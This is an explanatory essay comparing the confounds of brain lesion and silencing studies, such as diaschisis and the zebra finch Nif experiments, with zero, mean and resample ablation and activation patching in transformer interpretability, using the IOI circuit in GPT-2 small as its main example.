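# Lesion-study confounds and their counterparts in the ablation and patching of neural networks

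## What is inferred when a part of a brain or network is disabled?

In a lesion study, researchers try to find out what a part of the brain does by looking at what goes wrong without it. A lesion is permanent destruction of brain tissue by disease, injury or experiment. The method dates back at least to the 1820s, when Jean Pierre Flourens cut tissue out of animals' brains, and much of what neuroscientists believe about where language and memory are located comes from it. Researchers in interpretability, who try to explain how a trained artificial neural network produces its outputs, now run a very similar experiment. A standard method is to overwrite some internal part of the network and see what the output loses.

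Interpretability researchers have had about a decade to learn how their experiments can mislead, compared with the two centuries neuroscientists have had with lesion studies. They have much better instruments, but it is not obvious which of the errors in lesion studies those instruments prevent.

### From damage to function

The most famous lesion of the 20th century belonged to a patient known as H.M. Surgeons had removed part of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus, and afterwards he had severe trouble forming new memories. Brenda Milner and her colleagues concluded that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring memories. Investigators in this tradition infer a function from a dysfunction, according to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, and the inference has four steps:

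1. Disable part P.
2. Observe that behaviour B fails.
3. Conclude that P is necessary for B.
4. Conclude that P computes B.

Neuroscientists value lesions because they provide evidence about whether a behaviour depends on a brain area. A brain scan shows which areas are active while someone does a task, but an active area may not be needed for the task. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* ranks lesion evidence above imaging for this reason.

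Even so, Grobstein, whose argument *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* revisits, criticized step 3 because damage in one place can change how a distant, intact place works (neurologists call the resulting loss of function diaschisis). Circuitry that could produce the behaviour may then survive without producing it. On this view, a lesion can prove that the remaining tissue is adequate for whatever the animal still does, but not that the missing tissue was necessary for what it no longer does. The review argues that this is too strong where the link between damage and symptom holds steady over time and from person to person. It also questions whether a lost region was ever "necessary" if the symptom fades once the surviving circuits adapt.

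Step 4 is harder to justify. The psychologist Richard Gregory illustrated the problem with a radio in an interview for Web of Stories. Removing a part may make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean the part's function was to suppress howling. The radio is now a different system, and every remaining part works in a different internal environment.

When disabling a part removes a function, it is easy to misread what the part did. A radio's music stops when its power supply is cut, although the power supply does no tuning or decoding. Neuroscientists would call its role permissive, because other parts need it in order to work but it supplies none of the information that shapes the result. A part with an instructive role does supply that information. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, discuss a proposed test for telling the two roles apart, in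 which animals recover from losing a permissive area but not from losing an instructive one. They are wary of the test because other circuits might eventually take over an instructive role too. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, try to separate the two roles by comparing brief with sustained silencing of the same area.

Locating a computation is also different from describing it. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies David Marr's three levels of analysis to a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it adds digits in some notation, decimal or binary, and carries. At the implementation level, it does this with gears or silicon. Someone who pulled out chips until the sums came out wrong would learn something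 about the implementation, but might still not know whether the machine worked in decimal or binary.

### Ways to disable brain tissue

Natural lesions come mostly from strokes and head injuries, so researchers cannot choose where they occur. The location of a stroke depends on the blood vessels, so some regions are damaged far more often than others, and the damage is almost never confined to the area of interest. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, add that patients typically reach the laboratory days, weeks or years after the injury, by which time the brain may have reorganised.

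In animals, experimenters can choose the site of the lesion. A surgeon can remove tissue by suction, which works well for large, visible areas but tends to cut fibres of passage, the nerve fibres that run through an area without starting or ending there. Chemical lesions spare these fibres. An injected toxin such as ibotenic acid kills nerve cells by overstimulating them, though it is hard to establish how far the toxin spread.

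Silencing suppresses activity temporarily. The usual drug is muscimol, which mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. It takes ten to twenty minutes to reach full effect and wears off after a few hours. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* explains that muscimol acts on the cell body and dendrites, so it too spares passing fibres. Optogenetic silencing takes effect within milliseconds. Experimenters use a virus or genetically engineered animals to get a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons, and a pulse of light then quiets the target, either directly or by exciting the inhibitory cells around it. Often only a fraction of the targeted cells respond.

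The method used to disable a part can reverse what researchers infer about its function. Bell and Bultitude describe work on the frontal eye fields, a brain area involved in controlling gaze. Patients with permanent damage there were worse at holding back eye movements, but people got better at it when researchers temporarily disrupted the same area with magnetic pulses through the skull.

### A transformer and one of its tasks

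Most of the network experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Attention layers consist of several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are small networks of artificial neurons that process each position separately.

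If $x_i$ is the residual stream on its way into attention layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}(x_i)$ is what head $j$ of that layer outputs, then the stream leaves the layer as

$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

Each head's contribution is a separate term in a sum, so a researcher can replace one term without changing the others in that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. A forward pass is one run from input to logits. The weights stay frozen during these experiments, so the network doesn't learn from the damage, and the same input gives the same activations every time.

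Much of the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of sentence. The model, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* because it has an obvious solution that a person can state, which is to collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over.

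Wang and colleagues scored the model by logit difference, the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. They traced most of this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads. In outline, Duplicate Token Heads detect that John has already appeared, S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) reduce attention to John, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

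*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI as a test case because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing circuit to compare against. It reports an accuracy of about 80% for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure, but they count only whether the model ranked Mary above John, so the difference may come mostly from the scoring.

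### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means overwriting its activation, the number or vector it outputs, so that it no longer carries information about the current input. The component may be an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a direction in activation space. Wang and colleagues describe a "knockout", which should turn off the chosen components and preserve every other computation.

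To disable a component of a network, a researcher has to replace its output with another value: zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. Even deleting an attention head amounts to replacing its output with zero, because the residual stream is a sum.

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces the output of one MLP layer with the saved version, and measures how far the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, repeating this for each layer. Both prompts are in English and ask for a landmark's location, so the patch isolates the effect of changing the landmark, whereas ablating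 the layer would disturb everything it contributes.

This control also causes patching to miss components that act the same way on both prompts, however much the answer depends on them. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find the components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that make the model answer with a country.

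Patching can test whether an activation is necessary for a behaviour or sufficient to restore it, depending on the direction of the copying. Suppose the clean prompt is the Mary and John sentence, and the corrupted prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. In noising, a researcher copies a head's corrupted activation into the clean run. If Mary's lead over John collapses, the head was carrying something necessary. Noising is also a form of ablation, with the replacement value drawn from another input. In denoising, the researcher copies the head's clean activation into the corrupted run. If Mary's lead returns, that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

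Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits that neither result implies the other. Component C depends on A and B and feeds the output.

| Circuit | Components that noising finds | Components that denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A, B and C | C only |
| C = A OR B | C only | A, B and C |

Restoring A has no effect in the AND circuit while B is still corrupted, and corrupting A has no effect in the OR circuit while B is still intact. Real transformers contain both arrangements. A later head that relies on an earlier one behaves like an AND, and redundant heads behave like an OR.

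"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning in patching. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head that carries "Nobel" forward and one later neuron that combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation makes the model predict "Prize" again. But that activation depends on the head's output in the clean run, so the result does not show that the neuron would be enough without the head.

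Neuroscientists have a rough equivalent of each direction. They test necessity with lesions and muscimol, and they can add activity with electrical microstimulation. *Cortical Mechanisms of Multisensory Linear Self-motion Perception* describes microstimulation as introducing an artificial signal into the circuit. A denoising patch is considerably more refined because it adds a signal that the network itself produced on a real input. Software now uses this vocabulary too. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score other models' answers during training, lists noising as its measure of necessity, denoising as its measure of sufficiency, and zero ablation as a measure of the effect of removing a component.

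### Lesions and ablations as one causal test

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats lesions and ablations as the same kind of experiment and describes it formally. Its general aim is to define when a small causal model, with variables a person can understand, is a faithful simplification of a large one such as a neural network. Roughly, a change to the network must have the result that the matching change to the small model predicts.

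For an ablation, the small model needs only three variables. $X$ is the input and $Y$ the output. $Z$ is a switch, set to 0 when the component has the value that the input would normally give it and to 1 when it does not. Both $X$ and $Z$ act on $Y$, a shape known in causal theory as a collider. Write $N(x)$ for the intact network's output and $D(x)$ for the deficit that the researcher expects, for instance wrong captions on pictures of dogs. Then

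$$Y = \begin{cases} D(x) & \text{if } z = 1 \text{ and the deficit covers input } x \\ N(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The small model fits exactly if ablating the component produces the predicted deficit and changes no other behaviour. The same diagram describes a lesion study if "component" is replaced with "brain area".

In the diagram, $Z$ is either on or off, and no variable stands for the concept "dog" or for the values it might take. As Geiger and colleagues note, an ablation can therefore help determine whether a model uses a concept but not how the model uses it, so the test provides no evidence for step 4 of the lesion inference.

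Activation patching can reveal more than ablation because it replaces an activation with one that carries information about another input. Suppose someone proposes that GPT-2 small tracks which name occurs twice in a sentence. They can run the proposed algorithm on one sentence with that variable set to its value for a second sentence. They can then make the matching change in the network, by copying in the corresponding activation from its run on the second sentence, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It tests a claim about what an activation represents, but someone has to think of the right claim first.

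Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, put a similar limit on what researchers may conclude, using the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, this shows only that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold up against new attempts to trick the model. They make the same complaint about circuits. Ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but researchers often claim in print that the circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour.

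### The case for optimism

Still, interpretability researchers have reasons to expect better results than neuroscientists get. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, set them out in his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He begins by admitting that he knows little about neuroscience and is sometimes struck by how much easier his own job is.

Researchers can record the response of every neuron in an artificial network to millions of inputs, without recording noise or synaptic fatigue. They also know the strength of every connection, whereas neuroscientists struggle even to map which cells connect. There may be far fewer units to study, too, because many image networks reuse the same weights across the whole picture. Olah estimated that early vision in one such network, InceptionV1, has about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with some 150 million in the human primary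 visual cortex.

Researchers can change any unit in a neural network. Olah called optogenetics a major advance for neuroscience, but observed that the same manipulation is trivial in a network. By 2021 researchers had ablated neurons to remove trees and windows from generated images, and had blinded a game-playing agent to one enemy without impairing its other skills.

Anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can repeat the same run exactly. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it, and a colleague can never study that same cell. But every laboratory that downloads the standard copy of InceptionV1 can study the same car detector, unit 4c:447.

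Geiger and colleagues are just as confident, writing that, unlike brains, economies or the weather, deep learning models can be measured and manipulated with perfect precision, so researchers can hold claims about them to the highest experimental standard. Olah repeated much of his case in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. According to one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), the talk was poorly received and the audience applauded a hostile question. The attendee agreed with Olah on the technical points and objected mainly that many people in the room wanted to understand brains.

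How far these advantages of access and control help depends on why inferences from lesions fail. If neuroscientists have misjudged brain areas because toxins spread and patients recover, then exact and repeatable interventions should fix the problem. But in Gregory's radio example, an engineer can cleanly remove and replace a part a thousand times and still wrongly conclude, because the radio howls without it, that the part's function is to suppress howling. How much of the trouble with lesions came from imprecise methods, and how much comes from removing one part of a connected system?

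## Why can silencing one brain area disable another that is intact?

Even a perfectly placed lesion deprives other areas of the signals that the destroyed tissue used to send them, and those areas can lose function as a result. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow described this effect, called diaschisis, in 1914. If a behaviour fails after the lesion, either the destroyed area or an intact area that lost its input could have been producing it.

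### Diaschisis after a stroke

The usual explanation is based on the wiring of the cortex. *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* (Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure, 2022) points out that almost all long-range connections in the cortex are excitatory, so activity in one area makes cells in the distant areas it connects to more likely to fire. Inhibition comes mostly from nearby cells. A stroke therefore takes excitation away from distant areas but leaves their local inhibition in place, and their activity drops.

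Over the following weeks the inhibition weakens too. In one group of stroke patients, receptors for the brain's main inhibitory transmitter became scarcer on the undamaged side between the first and third month, and the patients with the largest decline had regained the most movement. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure think that the cortex is restoring its balance of excitation and inhibition and that this helps patients recover, but the correlation doesn't show whether the decline caused the recovery or resulted from it.

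The best-known form is crossed cerebellar diaschisis, in which a stroke on one side of the cerebrum lowers blood flow and metabolism in the opposite half of the cerebellum. Strokes can also reduce activity in the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) on the same side, or in the matching region of the other hemisphere.

*Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* (Jia, Sheng and Naeije, 2025) pooled 66 studies covering 3,021 patients and found diaschisis in 53% of them (95% confidence interval 47 to 58%). The rate depended heavily on the type of scan. It was 67% with arterial spin labelling, an MRI method that tracks magnetically tagged blood, and 58% with PET (positron emission tomography), but only 28% with an MRI method that tracks an injected contrast agent. The 67% figure comes from only four studies and the 28% figure from three. Age had no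 measurable effect on the rate, and stroke severity had little.

The 53% mostly reflects the cerebellum, since 51 of the 66 studies reported only the crossed cerebellar form. It also mostly reflects measurements of blood flow and metabolism. A dip in blood flow doesn't prove that an area has stopped functioning, or that it causes any of the patient's symptoms.

A car crash at 18 left a patient known as SM with a lesion of about one cubic centimetre in the part of the right hemisphere that responds to objects. He could name 61% of pictured objects, compared with 97% for healthy people. When experimenters cut each picture into four squares and shuffled them, he could name 9%, compared with about 80% for healthy people. The problem was so severe that researchers first suspected damage to both hemispheres.

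The matching region in SM's left hemisphere is structurally intact. It responded normally when he looked at objects but abnormally when he had to tell them apart, so an easy task would not have revealed the problem. Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues (2025, *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage*) recorded from his scalp almost thirty years after the crash and still found a weakened response to object shape on the left, though only in brain waves of 4 to 8 hertz. They compared one patient with five controls, and a head injury can also cause damage too diffuse for a scan to show.

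Nobody recorded from SM's left hemisphere before the crash, and almost no stroke patients have recordings from before their stroke. In animals, researchers can compare recordings from before and after the damage.

### Skills that survive a lesion but not silencing

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat settles on its own precise sequence of paw movements to fill the gap. The laboratory already knew that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex. But when the researchers used muscimol to silence the motor cortex opposite the preferred paw in five trained rats, the movements became erratic and far fewer attempts came within 20% of the target interval. They estimated that the drug directly affected a much smaller volume than the earlier lesions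 had destroyed.

One rat went through both procedures. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the comparison began when Bence Ölveczky, who leads the laboratory, accidentally damaged the rat's motor cortex while injecting muscimol and decided to destroy the region completely with a toxin. The rat had failed under the lowest dose of muscimol given to any rat in the group. Ten days after the lesion, with no practice in between, it pressed the lever as well as before.

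Exciting motor cortex also disrupted the skill. In five other rats, Otchy and colleagues used light to excite neurons there for one second, starting at the first lever press. A 50-millisecond pulse, which they tried in three of these rats, was less disruptive but still lowered the success rate. Neither pulse caused visible movement in resting rats. Rats with no motor cortex, after some days of recovery, therefore performed the skill better than rats whose motor cortex was abnormally active.

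Motor cortex sends signals to several deeper structures that control movement, and the researchers suspected that a sudden change in those signals had disrupted the deeper structures. But they didn't know which circuits produce the lever sequence, so they didn't know where to look for the disruption. They turned to the zebra finch, whose song circuits are much better mapped.

An adult male zebra finch sings one short, highly repeatable courtship song. An area called HVC appears to set the song's timing, and a smaller area, Nif (nucleus interface), sends HVC excitatory signals. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, which began singing again two days later with songs much like their old ones. They silenced Nif with muscimol in five other birds, which usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled subsong, the formless babble of a young bird just starting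 to learn.

Adult birds also produce subsong after losing HVC. With Nif silenced, birds sang syllables whose lengths did not differ significantly from those that other researchers had recorded in birds without HVC. Silencing Nif thus looked like destroying HVC, which receives input from Nif. The same dose placed above Nif, nearer to HVC, had no effect, so it is unlikely that the drug had leaked into HVC.

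Contrary to this result, an earlier attempt to silence Nif in adult birds produced no obvious change in song. Otchy and colleagues discount that attempt because they are unsure how much drug the birds received. All of their own injections into Nif badly degraded the song.

### What happens in HVC

To watch the remote effect directly, the researchers put electrodes in HVC, then burned out Nif on the same side with an electric current while the bird was singing. They tried this in 11 birds, and most of the data came from the four in which they destroyed more than 80% of Nif.

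HVC's background activity collapsed at once. The birds resumed singing after about 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were unrecognisable. Even when a song resembled the old one, the pattern of HVC activity during it was strikingly different from before. Different aspects of the song and of HVC's activity then recovered at different speeds:

| Measure | Recovery after damage to Nif |
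|---|---|
| HVC activity between songs | Time constant of 3.4 hours |
| Acoustic structure of the song | No significant difference from day 2 |
| HVC activity pattern during song | Within normal day-to-day drift by day 3 |
| Tempo, damage on one side | Slow for 4 days |
| Tempo, damage on both sides | Still slow after 7 days |

The more of Nif the current destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed. The correlation between the size of the lesion and the similarity of HVC's activity before and after was −0.91. All 11 birds received much the same current, so a direct shock to HVC is unlikely to explain this pattern.

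The team then built a model of how HVC might fail and recover. It has 1,200 neurons in 80 groups of 15. Each group excites the next, like a row of dominoes, and a song is complete when the activity reaches the last group. The voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g\,(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + I_{\text{chain},i} + I_{\text{Nif},i} + \text{noise},$$

where $c$ is the cell's capacitance, $g$ measures how fast charge leaks away, $I_{\text{chain},i}$ is the current from the previous group and $I_{\text{Nif},i}$ is the current from Nif. A neuron rests at −60 millivolts and fires at −50.

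With the values the team chose, the average current from Nif would by itself raise a neuron's voltage by only about 1 of those 10 millivolts. But input from the chain brings some neurons almost to the threshold, and many of these fail to fire without the Nif current. The next group then receives weaker input, so the activity travels more slowly and often dies out before the end of the chain.

The model recovers through homeostasis, the tendency of neurons to adjust their own excitability until they are about as active as usual. Each time a neuron stays silent through a simulated song, its firing threshold drops by a microvolt, and each time it fires too much the threshold rises by the same amount. After a few thousand songs, activity again reaches the end of the chain at close to its old speed. The chain held the order of events throughout, so no part of the song has to be relearned or stored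 somewhere new.

The model predicts that birds will sing slowly and stop early after losing Nif, and the birds with damage on one side did both. However, the team set some of the model's values to approximate their experimental results. They also got similar behaviour by adjusting the leak or the strength of the connections instead. The match therefore supports homeostasis in general but does not identify the mechanism, and Otchy and colleagues accept that something else could explain the recovery.

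Later work on HVC slightly complicates this account. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports an experiment in which researchers permanently muted HVC's inhibitory neurons. The song stayed normal for a day or two, bore no resemblance to the original by day ten, and eventually recovered, although the activity of HVC's neurons had only partly recovered. A bird can evidently regain its song without regaining the same HVC activity, so a normal song is weak evidence that the circuit behind it is working as it did before.

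### Why the animals could not practise

Neuroscientists had long known that temporarily silencing a brain area tends to impair behaviour more than permanently lesioning it. They usually reasoned that an animal with a lesion has time to learn another way of doing the task, so silencing shows more accurately what the area does. This explanation is hard to rule out for vision or ordinary movement, because an animal practises both all day in its cage.

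Otchy and colleagues chose such specialised skills because an animal can't practise them in everyday behaviour. A rat, for example, can't practise a lever sequence without a lever. The rats in the lesion study had no lever until five to ten days after surgery, and the finches with chemical lesions did not sing until the second day. Both skills then reappeared in each animal's own earlier form, including the particular path of a rat's paw. The animals had not practised in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the skills by trial and error.

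The argument is weaker for the birds with electrodes in HVC, because they were singing again within hours and had plenty of practice while HVC recovered. The evidence from these birds is that the pattern of HVC activity moved back towards normal mainly overnight, when they were not singing, whereas the overall strength of the activity recovered during the day. This is suggestive at best, because there were only four birds and the daytime change in the pattern just missed statistical significance.

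### Was the silenced area contributing after all?

Otchy and colleagues concluded that silencing had made Nif and motor cortex look more important for these skills than they are. Ölveczky told Scientific American that methods such as optogenetics may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does. Karl Deisseroth, who helped invent optogenetics, was not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations had different effects. He said that any one manipulation may provide only partial information.

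But the same results may also mean that Nif does help to produce the song in a normal adult, and that HVC can learn to manage without it. A bird's singing a week after losing Nif is therefore not direct evidence of what Nif did before the loss.

Some evidence suggests that Nif sends HVC more than a general boost. *An avian cortical circuit for chunking tutor song syllables* notes that Nif neurons projecting to HVC burst at the start of syllables and that Nif lesions affect syllable order. Silencing Nif in young birds makes their developing song lose its structure, and they copy a tutor less well if Nif is silenced during the lesson. *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird* suggests that Nif's contribution changes as the bird grows up, because silencing it returns juvenile song to subsong but disrupts adult song for only hours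 to days.

The juvenile results are weaker evidence than they seem, because silencing Nif in a young bird also removes excitation from HVC. The loss of song could therefore be the same remote effect that Otchy and colleagues found in adults. The bursts at syllable onset are better evidence that Nif contributes to song, since they carry timing information that HVC could use. The slow tempo of birds that had lost Nif on both sides is also better evidence, because it had not returned to normal when the week of measurements ended. Nif therefore probably contributes to adult song, but much less than the subsong under muscimol would suggest.

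The terms "permissive" and "instructive" entered neuroscience's debate over silencing largely through this study, which borrowed them from genetics and molecular biology. Otchy and colleagues judged that Nif and motor cortex probably play permissive roles in these skills, meaning that they keep other circuits working without supplying them with information. They count an area as instructive only if its contribution is "not otherwise available" to the system. If two areas could each supply the same information, neither would count as instructive, even if the animal normally relied on one of them.

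Quintana and colleagues drop this condition and look for the "default" area, the one that an animal normally relies on. They tested the primary visual cortex (V1) in 13 mice that had learned to lick when a faint striped pattern appeared on a screen. For six sessions, light silenced V1 on a random third of the trials. For the next six, the light stayed on for the whole session, about an hour. Then they went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials.

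In the first stage, the mice needed much higher contrast to see the pattern when V1 was silent. During continuous silencing their performance recovered, as it often does after a lesion. The third stage separates the two explanations. If V1 had merely been keeping some other area excitable, and that area had since adjusted, then silencing V1 for a few seconds should no longer have impaired performance. But the deficit came back on the first day. Quintana and colleagues conclude that the mice normally use V1 for this task and turn to other areas only when V1 is unavailable for long enough.

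The mice's hit rate in the first fifth of a session of continuous silencing was about the same as at the end of the previous session. This counts against one defense of the permissive reading, which is that the other area's adjustment wore off between sessions, when V1 was active and the area could have gone back to depending on it. If that had happened, the mice should have begun every session badly and improved as it went on.

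The light cut V1's firing by about three quarters during continuous silencing, so the mice might also have learned to use the remaining activity. In that case, they would still have been relying on V1. The experiment did not directly test Nif or motor cortex in rats, where the answer could well be different.

Lesions aren't a clean standard for judging silencing, either. When Quintana and colleagues removed V1 from seven mice, the visual thalamus on the same side lost a large share of its neurons, a remote effect that worsens with time. They also cite a study in which mice could tell tones apart again within hours of losing auditory cortex, but did not recover when researchers silenced the area for just as long. The length of the interruption therefore can't be the only thing that matters.

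### Inferring remote effects from healthy brains

Remote effects also gave neurologists a possible explanation for why patients with damage in quite different places can have the same symptom. The damaged places may all connect to a common network. In 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping to find such networks. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, more than 200 published studies and at least seven current clinical trials rely on it, many of them looking for places to stimulate the brain in conditions such as depression or addiction.

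The method doesn't require recording the patients' brain activity. Researchers lay the outline of each patient's lesion over a standard map of connectivity, typically made by scanning about 1,000 healthy people at rest. Two regions count as connected if their activity rises and falls together. The researchers look up which regions are connected to each lesion's location, then combine the results across patients. The combined result predicts where remote effects should occur but, unlike the HVC recordings, doesn't measure them.

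In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that the procedure produces nearly the same map whatever the disease. Their case rests on writing the whole method as one line of algebra. Let $C$ be the standard map as a table, with a row and a column for each brain region and the strength of their connection in each cell. Let $\mathbf{m}_s$ be a list that marks which regions patient $s$ has lost. Then, leaving aside thresholds and constants,

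$$\text{network map} = \sum_s \mathbf{m}_s C.$$

Multiplying by $\mathbf{m}_s$ selects the rows of $C$ that belong to the lesion. For one patient, the result is one row or the average of a few. When researchers add the rows for many patients whose lesions are scattered across the brain, the total approaches the sum of all the rows. That sum shows how strongly each region is connected to the brain as a whole, and it is the same for migraine as for schizophrenia because $C$ never changes.

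The map resembles the sum of all rows even with few patients. In simulations with scattered lesions, the correlation between the two exceeded 0.44 with ten lesions and 0.62 with 20 to 25, a typical number for a published study. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also replaced the lesions behind a published network for disrupted agency, the sense of controlling one's own actions, with randomly placed ones. In 1,000 attempts, the median correlation with the original map was 0.84.

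They then re-analysed 102 published networks. Of these, 78 significantly resembled the sum of the rows, but the average correlation with that sum across all the networks was only 0.40. The networks for amnesia and psychosis correlated at 0.80 with each other. Where lesion data were available, nine general features of the standard map accounted for 93% of the variation in the results.

Fox and Boes replied that they knew about the convergence and had ways to deal with it. The main one is to compare patients who have a symptom with patients who have other lesions but lack the symptom, and to keep only the differences. Shan Siddiqi, a psychiatrist at Harvard who has co-authored more than 30 papers using the method, re-analysed data with Fox and posted the results in February 2026. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Siddiqi concluded that the maps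 do differ by condition and that the critics had misjudged how people use the method. Fox conceded that his group had never published clear instructions for these extra tests, so a reader could easily miss how much depended on them.

The algebra partly supports this defence. If two groups of patients both have scattered lesions, each group's map contains roughly the same sum of rows, and subtracting one map from the other removes that sum. What remains reflects differences in where the two groups' lesions lie. Van den Heuvel and colleagues answer that such tests are too easy to pass. In their simulations, sets of lesions that overlapped only modestly produced a "significant" network 64% of the time, and sets with somewhat more overlap almost always did. When they compared 78 of the maps with maps from random lesions, 70 could not be distinguished from the random ones even by a lenient criterion.

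Luca Cocchi, one of the critics, told The Transmitter that the method probably can't be fixed. František Váša of King's College London, who has not used the method in his work, takes a middle position because the critique did not rule out that the maps contain some information about particular conditions. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, believes it is sound. But her group has found that symptom-based lesion maps for unrelated conditions also converge on a similar pattern, and she wonders whether that pattern is meaningful.

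The critique is convincing about the simple version of the method, in which researchers add up the maps for one condition and name the result after it. For the version with comparison groups, it is unclear whether the connectivity map adds anything to knowing where the lesions are. Predicting new patients' symptoms would be a fair test, but the results so far conflict. In a 2020 study, the method could not predict stroke patients' deficits, while Boes says his laboratory often finds that it improves predictions in independent samples.

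## Can zero, mean or resample ablation break parts of a network it does not touch?

Silencing Nif disrupted HVC, which had not itself been silenced, by cutting off a steady background current. Similarly, overwriting one head's output in a transformer changes the sum that all later layers read from the residual stream. Training fitted those layers to sums that included the head's normal output. If they malfunction on the altered sum, the output gets worse, and a researcher may attribute to the head a computation that the later layers perform.

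How often this happens depends largely on what the researcher writes in place of the head's output.

### What each replacement value removes

Let $a(x)$ be a component's activation on input $x$. The network's output is $M(x)$ without intervention and $M(x; v)$ when a researcher replaces that activation with $v$. $D$ is the set of inputs under study, such as IOI sentences, and $x'$ is a second input drawn at random from $D$.

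| Method | Replacement value $v$ | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}[a(x')]$ | Whatever is the same on every input in $D$ |
| Resample ablation | $a(x')$ | Whatever is the same on every input, plus information about $x'$ |
| Counterfactual ablation | $a(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a near-copy of $x$ | Everything that $x$ and the near-copy share |
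| Gaussian noise at the input | $a(x + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise | Some of the information about $x$ |
| Optimal ablation | $\arg\min_v \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x; v), M(x)\big)$ | A constant that does the least harm |

In the last row, $L$ measures how far the altered prediction is from the original one. Li and Janson (2024) introduced this method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They find the constant by starting at the mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss. They call a method a total ablation if $v$ gives the later layers no information about the current input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all qualify. Gaussian noise and counterfactual ablation are only partial, because both keep some information about $x$.

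The effect of mean ablation depends on the dataset $D$ used to compute the mean. The correct completion of every IOI sentence is a name, so the average over IOI sentences preserves any constant signal that makes the model output a name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to those who only want to know how the model chooses between names.

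Li and Janson average activations across 20,000 IOI sentences, separately at each token position except the later ones, which they pool. The sentences vary in length, so without pooling, if only the longest sentence reached the final position, the mean there would be that sentence's own activation. They also do not zero-ablate the first position. It holds the same padding token in every sentence, and attention heads may read from it when no other token stands out.

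### A component that carries no information

Suppose a component has the activation $a = 10$ on every input. Another component's activation, $c$, is either 0 or 4, and this difference is all the network needs for its task. The output is

$$\text{ReLU}(a + c - 10),$$

where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The intact network outputs 0 when $c = 0$ and 4 when $c = 4$.

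If a researcher zeroes $a$, the sum inside the ReLU becomes −10 or −6, so the output is 0 either way. The network can no longer do its task, although $a$ never carried any information about the input and $c$ still takes the right values. The usual lesion inference would suggest that $a$ computes the answer.

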